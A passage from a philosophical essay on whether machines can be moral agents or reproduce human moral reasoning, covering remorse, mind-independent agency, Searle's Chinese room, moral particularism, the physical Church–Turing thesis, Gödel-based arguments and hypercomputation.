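3. It makes no sense to think of a machine feeling remorse. It has no life that guilt could ruin, and no face or body through which others could tell real remorse from a pretence.
4. So a machine can't make moral decisions.

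Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam knows his father better than anyone else does, but he is too distressed to decide and is running out of time. He asks Hal, which knows him better than anyone else does, what he should do, aware that he will have to live with the decision himself. Asking Hal seems much less shallow than consulting a panel of strangers through an app.

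The new example shows that a machine could be a good adviser, but it doesn't address the first step of Sparrow's argument. Adam is still responsible for the choice, as Gogoshin says. Hal emulates Adam's verdicts, and nothing in the story requires it to have values of its own.

Gogoshin has two other replies that apply more directly to machines as agents. The first is that people usually know what is right but fail to do it because they are selfish, impulsive or inattentive, whereas a machine might follow its own advice more easily. The second is that even if humans come to care about right and wrong through remorse, there may be other ways to do so. This second reply challenges the link between moral decisions and remorse. Sparrow, like Véliz, then has to explain why an agent that reliably noticed and acted on other people's needs would still lack something essential.

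His answer depends on the view that we see remorse in people's faces and in what they do afterwards, and normally have no reason to doubt it. Sparrow argues that no amount of output could remove doubt about a machine's remorse, and that if nobody could ever tell whether it was real, the distinction between real and false remorse would have no meaning for machines. Many philosophers would dispute the last step, because a claim can be true or false even if nobody can tell which. Sparrow calls his chain of arguments controversial. He adds that if a machine did come to share people's lives and expressions, it might be unclear whether it was still a machine. In that case, the conclusion that machines can't be moral would be true partly because of how he uses the word "machine".

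### Moral agents without minds

All of these arguments assume that a moral agent needs some kind of mind, or at least something very like one. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the assumption. They require three things of an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
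- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as one whose actions can do good or evil. They judge whether the agent is good or evil by setting a threshold on things an observer can measure. For example, a hospital might set a maximum safe dose for a program that controls a drug pump. The program is morally good if it always stays within the threshold and evil if it ever exceeds it. It doesn't need feelings or free will to be a moral agent, and it isn't responsible for what it does. Animals and organisations can be moral agents in this sense too.

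Whether something meets the three conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The seventeen-step drone, running once a second, responds to its sensors and changes state without them, but it isn't adaptable because its weights never change. A drone that learned better weights from experience would be adaptable. The machines Passamonti targets, which learn their morals, are therefore among the most likely to count as moral agents for Floridi and Sanders.

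Véliz objects that they separate moral agency from responsibility. In her view, calling someone a moral agent already means treating her as open to praise and blame. Hurricanes also cause harm, but nobody calls them agents. The comparison is a little unfair, since a hurricane doesn't learn from its mistakes, but the main objection is strong. People usually ask whether a machine is a moral agent because they want to know who should answer for the harm it causes. Under this definition, the pump program can be an evil moral agent while the responsibility lies entirely with other people, such as its designers. Véliz worries that calling it a moral agent would help those people avoid blame.

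Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "agent." Floridi and Sanders describe a useful category of machines whose actions need monitoring, and Véliz's argument doesn't show that the category is empty. But a machine can belong to it without reasoning about right and wrong, so belonging to it doesn't show that a machine emulates human moral reasoning.

### Whether agent and process can come apart

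Passamonti's argument assumes that a machine's process is distinct from the kind of thing it is, which philosophers of mind dispute.

Functionalists hold that what a state does determines which mental state it is, regardless of what it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. If moral agency consists of having the right mental states, then anything that runs the right process is a moral agent. For the same reason, a machine that runs the wrong process is the wrong kind of thing to be a moral agent, so placing the limit in the agent amounts to placing it in the process.

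John Searle argued in 1980 that following a program is never enough for understanding, using a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he matches the symbols against the rules and passes back other symbols, and the people outside receive excellent answers, though he understands none of it. By the same argument, a machine could answer questions about promises or drowning children without understanding them. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

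In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Searle says that people are machines and that an artificial machine with a nervous system enough like ours could think too. He also allows that people run programs, in some sense. He denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. So on his view, two systems could go through the same steps even though only one of them is a moral agent.

Powers argues that since people are entirely physical, there is nothing a computer must in principle lack. Searle's view reveals a gap in this argument. He would accept that people are entirely physical, but he would say that a brain has physical powers that a computer running the same program may not have, just as a heart can pump blood but a diagram of its valves can't.

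Gudmunsen's own position is functionalist about intentional states and does not require consciousness. On this view, designed systems are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible for what they do, but machines that evolved might be. If an agent's origin matters in this way, there is another way for agents to differ when their processes don't. Two machines could run the same program today and differ in moral agency because engineers designed one and the other evolved.

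### A machine that looks up every answer

A giant lookup table is a useful test for these views. In 1981, Ned Block described one designed for ordinary conversation. A moral version would store every possible description of a dilemma with the right verdict beside it. When someone asked it a question, it would find the matching row and read out the answer without doing any reasoning.

An ethicist who spent five minutes on each row could make a table for scenes described by ten yes-or-no facts, which has 1,024 rows, in a little over two working weeks. A complete table is physically impossible. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>200</sup> sequences of fifty words. Even if only one in 10<sup>100</sup> made sense, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The complete table can still be used as a thought experiment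 to test a definition.

The table is perfect if we judge it by its verdicts. It also stops after one lookup, so it meets Passamonti's requirement that a moral agent always reach a decision. If the rows covered whole conversations, it could even return an apology when someone criticised it and a different answer the next time. An observer who saw only its replies would think it adaptable, but one who saw the rows would know that its rules never changed. So for Floridi and Sanders, whether the table is an agent seems to depend on which observer's level of abstraction we choose.

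A functionalist can deny that the table is a moral agent without mentioning consciousness. If the woman at the canal stopped believing that children can drown, she would judge thousands of situations differently. The table has no state that plays this role. If someone changed the verdict in the row about the canal, every other row would stay the same, including one about a boy in a lake. The table's answers are consistent with one another only because whoever wrote them was consistent, and that person did the moral reasoning.

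Searle would also deny that the table understands anything, but his reason applies equally to a program that followed the woman's steps. The table therefore can't decide between him and the functionalists. The views differ over other machines:

| Machine | Judged by behaviour alone | Functionalism | Searle's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Moral agent | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent |
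| Program with the same functional states as a person | Moral agent | Moral agent | Not merely because of its program |
| Artificial brain with the causal powers of a human one | Moral agent | Moral agent | Could be a moral agent |

The middle row is the one that matters for explicit ethical machines. Testing the program's answers or inspecting its steps could not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same answers and agree about the steps.

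### What each side has to accept

If Passamonti's argument were sound, it would also apply to a conscious machine. Suppose his drone could feel pain, cared about the civilians and would be haunted by their deaths. These feelings would not give anyone a general method for proving that its program stops, so Passamonti would still have to deny that the drone was a moral agent. Most people who hold the agent claim would find this bizarre, since the drone would have everything they thought machines lacked. Véliz, for example, allows that robots might one day have values of their own, and says this would be because they could feel, not because they computed so well.

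Defenders of the agent claim have to accept that a machine could give the right answer in every case, however long it was tested, and still not be a moral agent. This position is consistent, and the lookup table makes it plausible. But it means they can't use a machine's mistakes as evidence that it isn't an agent, or promise that a real moral agent would make fewer. A hospital choosing between a conscientious doctor and a machine that feels nothing would still have to find out which made better decisions.

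Functionalists avoid both results, but they need to explain what process makes something a moral agent. The right outputs can't be enough, because the table has them too. If functionalists require the human process, they exclude the visitor from another planet who reasons well by different steps. They need a description that includes the woman and the visitor but not the table, and Semler's criteria for responding to moral reasons offer a start.

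## The argument that moral judgement cannot be written down as rules

Besides their argument about motives, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected to autonomous weapons because they thought a computer would need good moral judgement written down as a list of rules. Their main premise was uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of stated rules captures what a good moral judge would decide. This objection concerns the machine's process, and it doesn't rely on the halting problem.

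### McDowell's kind person

Aristotle held that generalisations about how to act are true only for the most part. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) developed this remark into an account of moral knowledge.

McDowell's example is a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. Such a person must also recognise what is fair. A teacher who gives a prize to the pupil who earned it may upset another pupil, but that is no reason to change the result. By the same argument, a kind person must have every other virtue too. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity, something like perception. Rules for kindness would therefore have to cover all the other virtues as well.

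McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. If courage requires someone to stay, the danger is "silenced", meaning it is not a reason to leave at all. Similarly, a good judge might see the value of the target as no reason to fire through a row of civilians, whereas the seventeen-step drone still gives the target 3 points.

A fixed ranking of concerns would make such judgements easy to program, but McDowell thinks nobody could write one in advance that covers every situation. He argues that however subtle the rules were, their author would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

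Many people resist this because they assume that consistent judgement must come from a rule. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. He thinks he is going on in the same way, and everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and the teacher's. McDowell thinks most people continue the series in the same way as each other because they share a "form of life", meaning their interests, reactions and sense of which things are alike.

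### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a related view, moral particularism. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he describes its strongest defensible version as the claim that rational moral thought doesn't depend on principles, even if a few happen to be true.

Dancy's main argument relies on the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if the viewer has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work this way too. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make it a good thing to do.

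Holism doesn't establish uncodifiability by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes the usual reply, which is that context might change reasons in regular ways that a rule could describe. A short formula can do this. Let *P* be 1 if someone promised to do an act and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be 1 if she promised under duress and 0 otherwise. A program could then score the promise as

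4*P* − 4*PD*

Suppose a program adds 4 points for a promise and subtracts 4 if the promise was forced. A free promise then adds 4 points and a forced one adds nothing. If the program subtracted 6 instead, a forced promise would count against the act by 2 points. So a program can easily handle reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another. The difficulty is that twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and each might need its own adjustment. Nobody could write them all by hand, though a network might learn many of them from examples.

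Dancy answers that if moral principles did fit a holistic world, they would be "cosmic accidents". That might disappoint a moral theorist, but a programmer could use an accidental regularity just as well as a deep one.

### Six versions of a rule about promises

Suppose a programmer wants to give a machine a rule about promises, beginning with the woman who promised to meet her father's train. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes how a verdict on a broken promise can reverse twice as more facts come in. The first two revisions follow that outline, and the next two use exceptions that Dancy discusses. The details and the last two cases are illustrative.

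| Version of the rule | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep every promise. | The woman can save the boy in the canal only if she misses the train. |
| 2. Keep it unless breaking it would save a life. | A signalman has promised to stay at his post. If he leaves to save the boy, two trains will collide and kill dozens of people. |
| 3. Keep it unless breaking it would save more lives than it costs. | A man has promised to help his cousin burgle a house. No lives are at stake. |
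| 4. As version 3, but also make an exception if the promised act is immoral. | A mugger with a knife made a woman promise to bring him more of her money tomorrow. |
| 5. As version 4, but also make an exception for duress. | The father rings to say that a neighbour will collect him, so his daughter needn't come. |
| 6. As version 5, but also make an exception if the other person cancels the promise. | The father cancelled only because his daughter falsely told him she was ill. |

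A seventh version could exclude cancellations that result from a lie. But perhaps the daughter lied because she was at home preparing his surprise party.

Dancy objects that the growing rule no longer states a reason. The daughter's promise is a reason to go to the station, but the fact that nobody forced her to make it is only a condition for the promise to count as a reason. The full rule would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it. This objection matters more to a philosopher than to a programmer, who would be happy with a complete guarantee.

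It is less clear whether anyone could write a complete rule. Dancy allows that critics might eventually run out of counterexamples. Six failures don't show that every finite rule fails, and nobody has a method, like the one in the halting proof, for constructing a counterexample to any proposed rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that no proposed principle has won wide agreement in the whole history of moral philosophy. This long record of failure is good evidence against rules short enough for people to state and discuss, but much weaker evidence against a rule ten thousand pages long.

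Version 4 also poses a problem for a machine, which would need moral judgement to apply the word "immoral". Many defenders of moral principles would accept this, since they expect people to use judgement when applying them. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that someone can reject "mechanical" moral decisions without being a particularist. The argument against machines can therefore rest on a weaker claim than particularism, namely that no stated rules work when applied without judgement.

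### From stated rules to programs

The argument from uncodifiability to the limits of machines has three premises:

1. A good moral judge can decide rightly in indefinitely many new situations.
2. No finite set of rules, applied mechanically, gives the same decisions.
3. A computer can only apply a finite set of rules mechanically.
4. So no computer can match the decisions of a good moral judge.

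In the second premise, "rules" means statements that tell people what to do and mention things like promises, lives and duress, but in the third it means instructions such as "multiply this number by that one". A trained network may contain three million weights without containing any moral rule that anyone has written. Philosophers' failure to state the right moral rule therefore doesn't rule out a setting of those weights that would produce the right verdicts.

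Turing identified this gap in 1950. He agreed that nobody can write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, since a fault might make red and green appear together. But he distinguished "rules of conduct", which people can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People might lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour.

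Failing to find such laws also does not rule them out. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. An observer might well have concluded that the replies followed no rule, even though a program produced them all.

McDowell's paper is compatible with Turing's point. McDowell allows that scientists might have physiological grounds for expecting the pupil to continue with 1002, 1004. He denies only that a rule operating mechanically in the pupil's mind explains why people are confident that he will. He also thinks that arithmetic depends on a shared form of life just as ethics does, only less obviously. But a pocket calculator can add 2 to 1000 and get 1002, even if it doesn't understand addition, so that dependence isn't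 enough to stop machines from matching human answers.

Most particularists accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This implies an exact mapping from complete non-moral descriptions to verdicts. Philosophers on both sides generally deny that this mapping is a principle, because it would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and useless as an explanation. A machine that only had to match the verdicts wouldn't need an explanation, but a mapping can exist without any program that computes it, at least if there are infinitely many situations. The argument therefore leaves open whether a machine could match the verdicts.

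Jackson, Pettit and Smith offer a reason for optimism in their argument against particularism. They argue that people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, so they must have picked up some pattern, even if it is only a long list of alternatives that nobody can state. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports Jay Garfield's reply that if people can learn the pattern, it should be short and clear. Yet hardly anyone has stated a convincing one even for the word "game". Tsu adds that defenders of the hidden pattern must explain how people pick up something so complicated.

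Trained networks partly meet Tsu's demand. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs although no one can state the rule it uses, so a pattern can be learned without being articulated. This doesn't settle whether morality has such a pattern. Dancy argues in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn moral concepts from instances that lack the kind of similarity his opponents require. He compares an experienced moral judge to someone who knows the many uses of "and", which does different jobs in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". This comparison is awkward for anyone who uses particularism to argue against machines, since language models handle "and" very well.

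Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify cases without principles. Marcello Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about this, using small networks that classify moral cases. Guarini gives an important role to "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity and are meant to express how cases resemble each other. If he is right, people can state more of moral judgement than Dancy thinks, which would make a programmer's task easier.

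### Graff's reply

Graff extends the argument to machines that learn. Drawing on McDowell and others, Graff holds that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Top-down machines are too rigid to have this skill. Bottom-up machines don't need anyone to state the rules, but they may generalise wrongly from their examples because they lack the form of life that guides people.

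McDowell notes that a child who sees a few examples, and hears some talk about why each act was right, can then deal with new cases. He thinks this would be even more remarkable if the child had to guess a hidden formula. He thinks human nature and a shared way of living already make some similarities stand out, and teaching refines the child's sense of them.

Examples alone leave open far too many ways to judge new cases. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 scenes. If a teacher labels 1,000 of them "right" or "wrong", there are still 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, ways to label the other 24. Any learner, human or machine, needs some tendency to prefer one of these to the rest, and a machine's tendency may differ from ours. If a machine's examples include many cancelled promises, all cancelled honestly, it might learn that cancelling always ends the obligation, and so excuse the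 daughter who lied about being ill.

Graff presents this as a risk and concludes only that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence. He also concedes that they may serve in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller role. Ranking housing applicants by published criteria might be one example, since housing officials are supposed to ignore much of what a friend would notice.

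One objection is that language models learn from a vast amount of text written by people who share a form of life. That text includes examples of right and wrong and discussion of the reasons behind them. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much of the human form of life is bodily. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, which cites Graff, considers how hormones, metabolism, feelings and the sense of one's own internal state may contribute to moral sensitivity, and whether computers could emulate them.

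Turing considered a body less important. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and thought it could learn without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller had a human body and grew up in a human family, so her case is weak evidence about a machine with neither.

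### Testing Graff's claim

Since Graff's claim is about generalisation, a fair test has to use cases unlike the training examples. Researchers could remove every case of a promise cancelled because of a lie, train the machine on the rest, and then ask it about the daughter. One answer could be luck, so they would have to repeat this with many kinds of exception. They would also need to know how often people agree with each other. If two people usually agree on 85 out of 100 such cases, a machine that agrees with people on 84 is doing about as well as a person, while one that agrees on only 60 is doing worse.

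If a machine did much worse on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and people did not, that would support Graff. The support would be stronger if the machine gave answers that nobody would defend, like the pupil's 1004, and if extra examples fixed each kind of mistake only for another to appear. Even then, the cause might be poor training. The best evidence that the machine made these mistakes because it lacked a form of life would be that machines with more humanlike bodies or upbringings did better after seeing the same examples.

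If machines performed no worse on many kinds of exception chosen by their critics, that would count heavily against Graff. With language models, the hard part is making sure the training text contained nothing similar. Agreement with most people is also only a rough substitute for agreement with McDowell's good judge. Testers could improve it by letting people discuss the cases before giving their verdicts, since McDowell thinks a skilful description can bring someone to see a case differently. Graff's defenders would have to say in advance what counts as unfamiliar, because otherwise they could dismiss any success by saying the cases weren't new enough.

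### Uncodifiability and undecidability

Undecidability and uncodifiability both seem to say that no set of rules is enough, but they have different consequences for machines.

| | Uncodifiability, with Graff's argument | Undecidability |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Stated rules that work without judgement and, for machines that learn, a shared form of life | A single program that answers every instance of a general question correctly |
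| Does it apply to people? | They can't state the rules either, but their form of life guides them | Yes, if a program could reproduce their reasoning |
| Would more data or time help? | More examples might, but more time alone wouldn't supply a form of life | They may settle particular instances, but never all of them |
| Standard of emulation it threatens | Verdicts in unfamiliar situations, and also procedure if the machine deduces its verdicts from stated rules | Verdicts, but only on questions with infinitely many instances |

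Graff's argument explains better than Passamonti's why people might succeed where machines fail. People share a form of life whether or not a program could reproduce their reasoning, so Graff doesn't have to assume that they do anything uncomputable.

A form of life helps to explain how people come to generalise well, but it is not a step in anyone's reasoning. If training happened to give a machine the same habits of generalisation, the machine would reach the same verdicts without having shared a human life. Graff's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that training will produce the right program, but it does not settle whether such a program exists.

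## Whether any physical machine could reproduce a person's moral reasoning

Passamonti's claim is much broader than Graff's doubts about what training is likely to produce. Passamonti extends the essay's conclusion to every machine that learns its morals from data, including those based on technology nobody has thought of yet, on the grounds that they all inherit the limits of "the physical devices upon which they are implemented". But a brain is a physical device too, and people also learn their morals from experience.

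This suggests a simple argument against the broad claim:

1. People reason about right and wrong.
2. They do so with their brains, which are physical systems.
3. So some physical systems can reason about right and wrong.

A dualist, who thinks that minds are not physical, would reject the second step. Fox repeats an objection from Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett that a non-physical event could affect the world only by causing a physical one, and that scientists who discovered non-physical events doing this would probably call them a new kind of physical event. This objection is incomplete, because calling the soul physical wouldn't tell engineers how to build one. But dualism doesn't support Passamonti's view, which places the obstacle in the machine's process.

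The argument doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. Suppose, though, that a laboratory grew a human brain from cells, gave it a body and raised it in a family. It would be artificial, and there would be no obvious reason to expect its moral reasoning to differ from ours. So it is false that no physical machine could reason as people do, unless "machine" excludes anything like a brain. A defensible version of the claim has to be limited to digital computers and based on something brains do that these computers cannot.

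### The physical Church–Turing thesis

If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a digital computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that a brain can. This thesis is easy to confuse with the original Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a clerk with unlimited time and paper could calculate by following rules. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019) that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing were writing about such people. The evidence for the original thesis is very strong. For example, mathematicians have defined this kind of calculation in several quite different ways, and all the definitions cover the same functions.

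The original Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk following a rulebook can compute. A drone operator wondering whether to fire is not such a clerk, and facts about clerks reveal little about what her neurons can do. The claim that the physical world is computable therefore needs its own evidence, and Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, says it is a mistake to infer it from the original thesis.

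Some of this comes from experience. Physicists have simulated a great variety of systems on ordinary computers, and *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion that physics should adopt the thesis as an axiom. There is a precedent in the second law of thermodynamics, which began with people's repeated failures to build a perpetual-motion machine. Fox gives a more theoretical argument:

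1. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe.
2. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system.
3. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time.
4. So a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can compute.

The extra time in the third step matters in practice because an exact description of just 300 particles, each with two possible states, can take 2<sup>300</sup> numbers.

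The argument isn't a proof either, because physicists have no established theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, and the true laws might include something that no program can compute. According to The Brains Blog's *The Unexplained Intellect*, the thesis assumes that the laws of nature contain no "oracles", meaning built-in sources of uncomputable answers. Robin Gandy, who had studied under Turing, set out four idealised principles of physics and proved that a machine obeying all of them can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. But a proof can't establish that brains satisfy those principles, and Copeland and Shagrir (2007), in *Physical computation*, doubt that all computing machines do, even idealised ones.

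Some versions of the thesis are also more plausible than others. Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) defends a modest version, which covers only what someone could use a physical system to compute. A bold version covers every physical process, and radioactive decay may be enough to refute it. Suppose a detector prints 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second, forever. Someone could list all possible programs, but no list contains every endless string of digits. The chance that any program produces the detector's exact string is therefore zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. This example doesn't count against the modest version, because the detector's digits aren't the answers to a question and so nobody could use it to work anything out.

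The same applies to randomness in the brain. If the operator's choice sometimes depends on a random event in a neuron, a designer could attach a detector of similar random events to the computer. The computer might not make the same choice she made on a particular night, but it could have the same tendencies.

### Computing, simulating and duplicating

A program computes what the operator's brain computes if it gives the same answer as she does to every question, whatever steps it uses. She answers only finitely many questions in her lifetime, so a lookup table could in principle match every verdict she ever gave, even if her brain did something uncomputable. That uncomputable ability could put her beyond all programs only if the range of questions were infinite.

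A program that simulates the brain's physics could reproduce a person's reasoning procedure as well as her verdicts, because it calculates how her neurons, or even her molecules, change from moment to moment. Her brain doesn't have to be a computer for this to work, just as the atmosphere doesn't have to be one for a computer to forecast the weather. In The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff accepts that computers can run mathematical models of neural systems to any finite precision, but he sees no evidence that neural systems themselves compute.

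It is harder to say how accurate the simulation must be, because small errors can grow. Suppose an error starts at one part in a trillion and doubles every tenth of a second. After about four seconds it is as large as the quantity it affects, and a millionfold increase in accuracy would delay this by only two seconds. However, a slight change in the operator's temperature could also send her thoughts in a different direction without making her a different person or a worse judge. A simulation that drifts from what she did may still reason as she does, if it only makes decisions she might have made.

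A duplicate would have the same physical powers as the original, but a simulation usually wouldn't. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, for example, though a simulated calculator does add. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks cognition is like addition, so a good enough emulation of thinking would be thinking. Searle would disagree, and the physical Church–Turing thesis can't settle the disagreement because it is only about what systems compute.

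### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that minds exceed computers rests on a mathematical theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

1. Suppose that a program, F, proves exactly the statements about whole numbers that a certain mathematician could prove.
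2. Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true if and only if F never proves it.
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove G, and so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can prove something that F can't, and F doesn't match her reasoning after all.

The standard reply is that the fourth step goes too far. The mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To drop the "if", she would have to know that F is consistent, and on the first assumption F is equivalent to her own reasoning. If F is consistent, it can't prove that it is. The argument therefore assumes that people know their own reasoning to be consistent. A mathematician can feel sure of her reasoning and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege felt sure of his axioms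 until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

This assumption is even less plausible for moral reasoning. Someone may believe that lying is always wrong and also that she was right to lie to protect a refugee, and she may not notice the conflict for years. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about arithmetic, they would need a further argument to show that the same ability helps anyone decide what to do about a boy in a canal.

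The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which IBTimes Australia reported, means that success at hard mathematics is no longer good evidence of an ability that computers lack. But it doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, because they argued that each program misses some truth, not that all programs miss the same one.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some undiscovered, uncomputable physical process, probably connected with quantum gravity. This would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false and give Passamonti's essay the difference it needs between people and computers. But Passamonti cites Penrose only for the claim that Turing machines can carry out any mechanical procedure, and doesn't argue that people can do more. Penrose's view also wouldn't rule out every kind of moral machine, since engineers who understood the process might be able to build a machine that used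 it.

### Hypercomputation

A hypercomputer is a device that could compute more than any Turing machine. The simplest imaginary one spends half a second on its first step, a quarter of a second on its second, an eighth on its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in one second, so it could tell whether any given program halts by running it for that second and checking whether it has halted.

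No known hardware can keep doubling its speed, but general relativity seems to offer another way. Shagrir and Pitowsky (2003), in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, describe a device compatible with the theory. Time can pass at different rates along different paths, and in some theoretical spacetimes a computer could run forever on one path while an observer on another waited a finite time. The computer would signal if its program halted. If the wait ended without a signal, the observer would know that the program never halts.

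Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, show that quantum effects prevent this. In ordinary flat spacetime, the observer can gain time on the computer by accelerating, but an accelerating observer finds that empty space feels hot. If she can survive a temperature *T* and travels for a time τ by her own clock, the computer's running time can be at most α times hers, where (in units that set the physical constants to 1)

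ln α ≤ π*T*τ

At room temperature, the limit allows the computer a factor of roughly *e* to the power of 10<sup>14</sup> for one second of the observer's time, although she would have to accelerate at more than 10<sup>21</sup> times Earth's gravity. That factor is still finite, and answering every halting question requires an infinite one. Borsten and Kim find similar limits, set by other quantum effects, in several curved spacetimes.

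Nothing in the human brain resembles these conditions. Also, people who take hypercomputation seriously usually expect machines to be capable of it. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025), a sceptical paper, attributes to Copeland and others the view that machines, unlike humans, could be hypercomputers. Passamonti needs humans, rather than machines, to have this ability.

### Minds as complex systems

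One can doubt that computers could reproduce human reasoning without supposing that brains use unknown physics. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, but they argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible. A computer needs a mathematical model to run. In their view, nobody can obtain an adequate model of a person, because people and their surroundings are complex systems, whose behaviour keeps changing with context and history.

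Their main technical idea is that such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They illustrate it with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by about 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If players start with £100, after 100 rounds they have about £13,000 on average because a few are extremely rich, while the typical player has 52p.

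Machine learning relies on something similar to the group average. The usual guarantees that a trained system will keep performing well assume that new cases come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith think this assumption always fails for human life. A machine that had learned about promises from the past century might have no reliable basis for judging promises in the next one.

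This is a fair warning that success isn't guaranteed, but the same is true of people. A child who learns from old examples also has to deal with new kinds of promise. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and say that human brains have it. They therefore need to explain how the brain, a physical system, can do this if no artificial system could.

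They also concede that a brain's behaviour might be computable if someone knew the equations and the starting conditions. They claim that nobody can obtain these for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which also exchange energy and information with their surroundings. Their argument is therefore compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis, although they also doubt that thesis.

They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events, and wouldn't predict an open environment. But the operator is only one person, and she can't predict an open environment either, so an exact simulation of her would be enough to emulate her reasoning.

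In his 2023 reply to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematics can fully model the brain, and that no mathematics could. The first may be true, but it doesn't imply the second. The halting theorem has a proof that rules out every possible program for checking whether other programs halt. Rapaport finds no comparable proof for complex systems, only a survey of methods that have failed so far and an appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists. He suggests that Newton's predecessors might have been equally pessimistic about physics before calculus.

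He also denies that a machine needs a perfect model. People act on incomplete knowledge all the time, and they would be overwhelmed if they took in everything. They misunderstand each other in emergencies and fail to get puns. Human abilities vary widely, so a machine only has to fall within the human range. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level machines are impossible, but a weaker defence of emulation, because a machine could make decisions within the human range by steps that no human uses.

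Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 essay, which doesn't mention Rapaport, predicts that machines will fail on text sequences that aren't in their training material. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later is hard to reconcile with this prediction, since no one had written such a proof before.

### How far brain emulation has got

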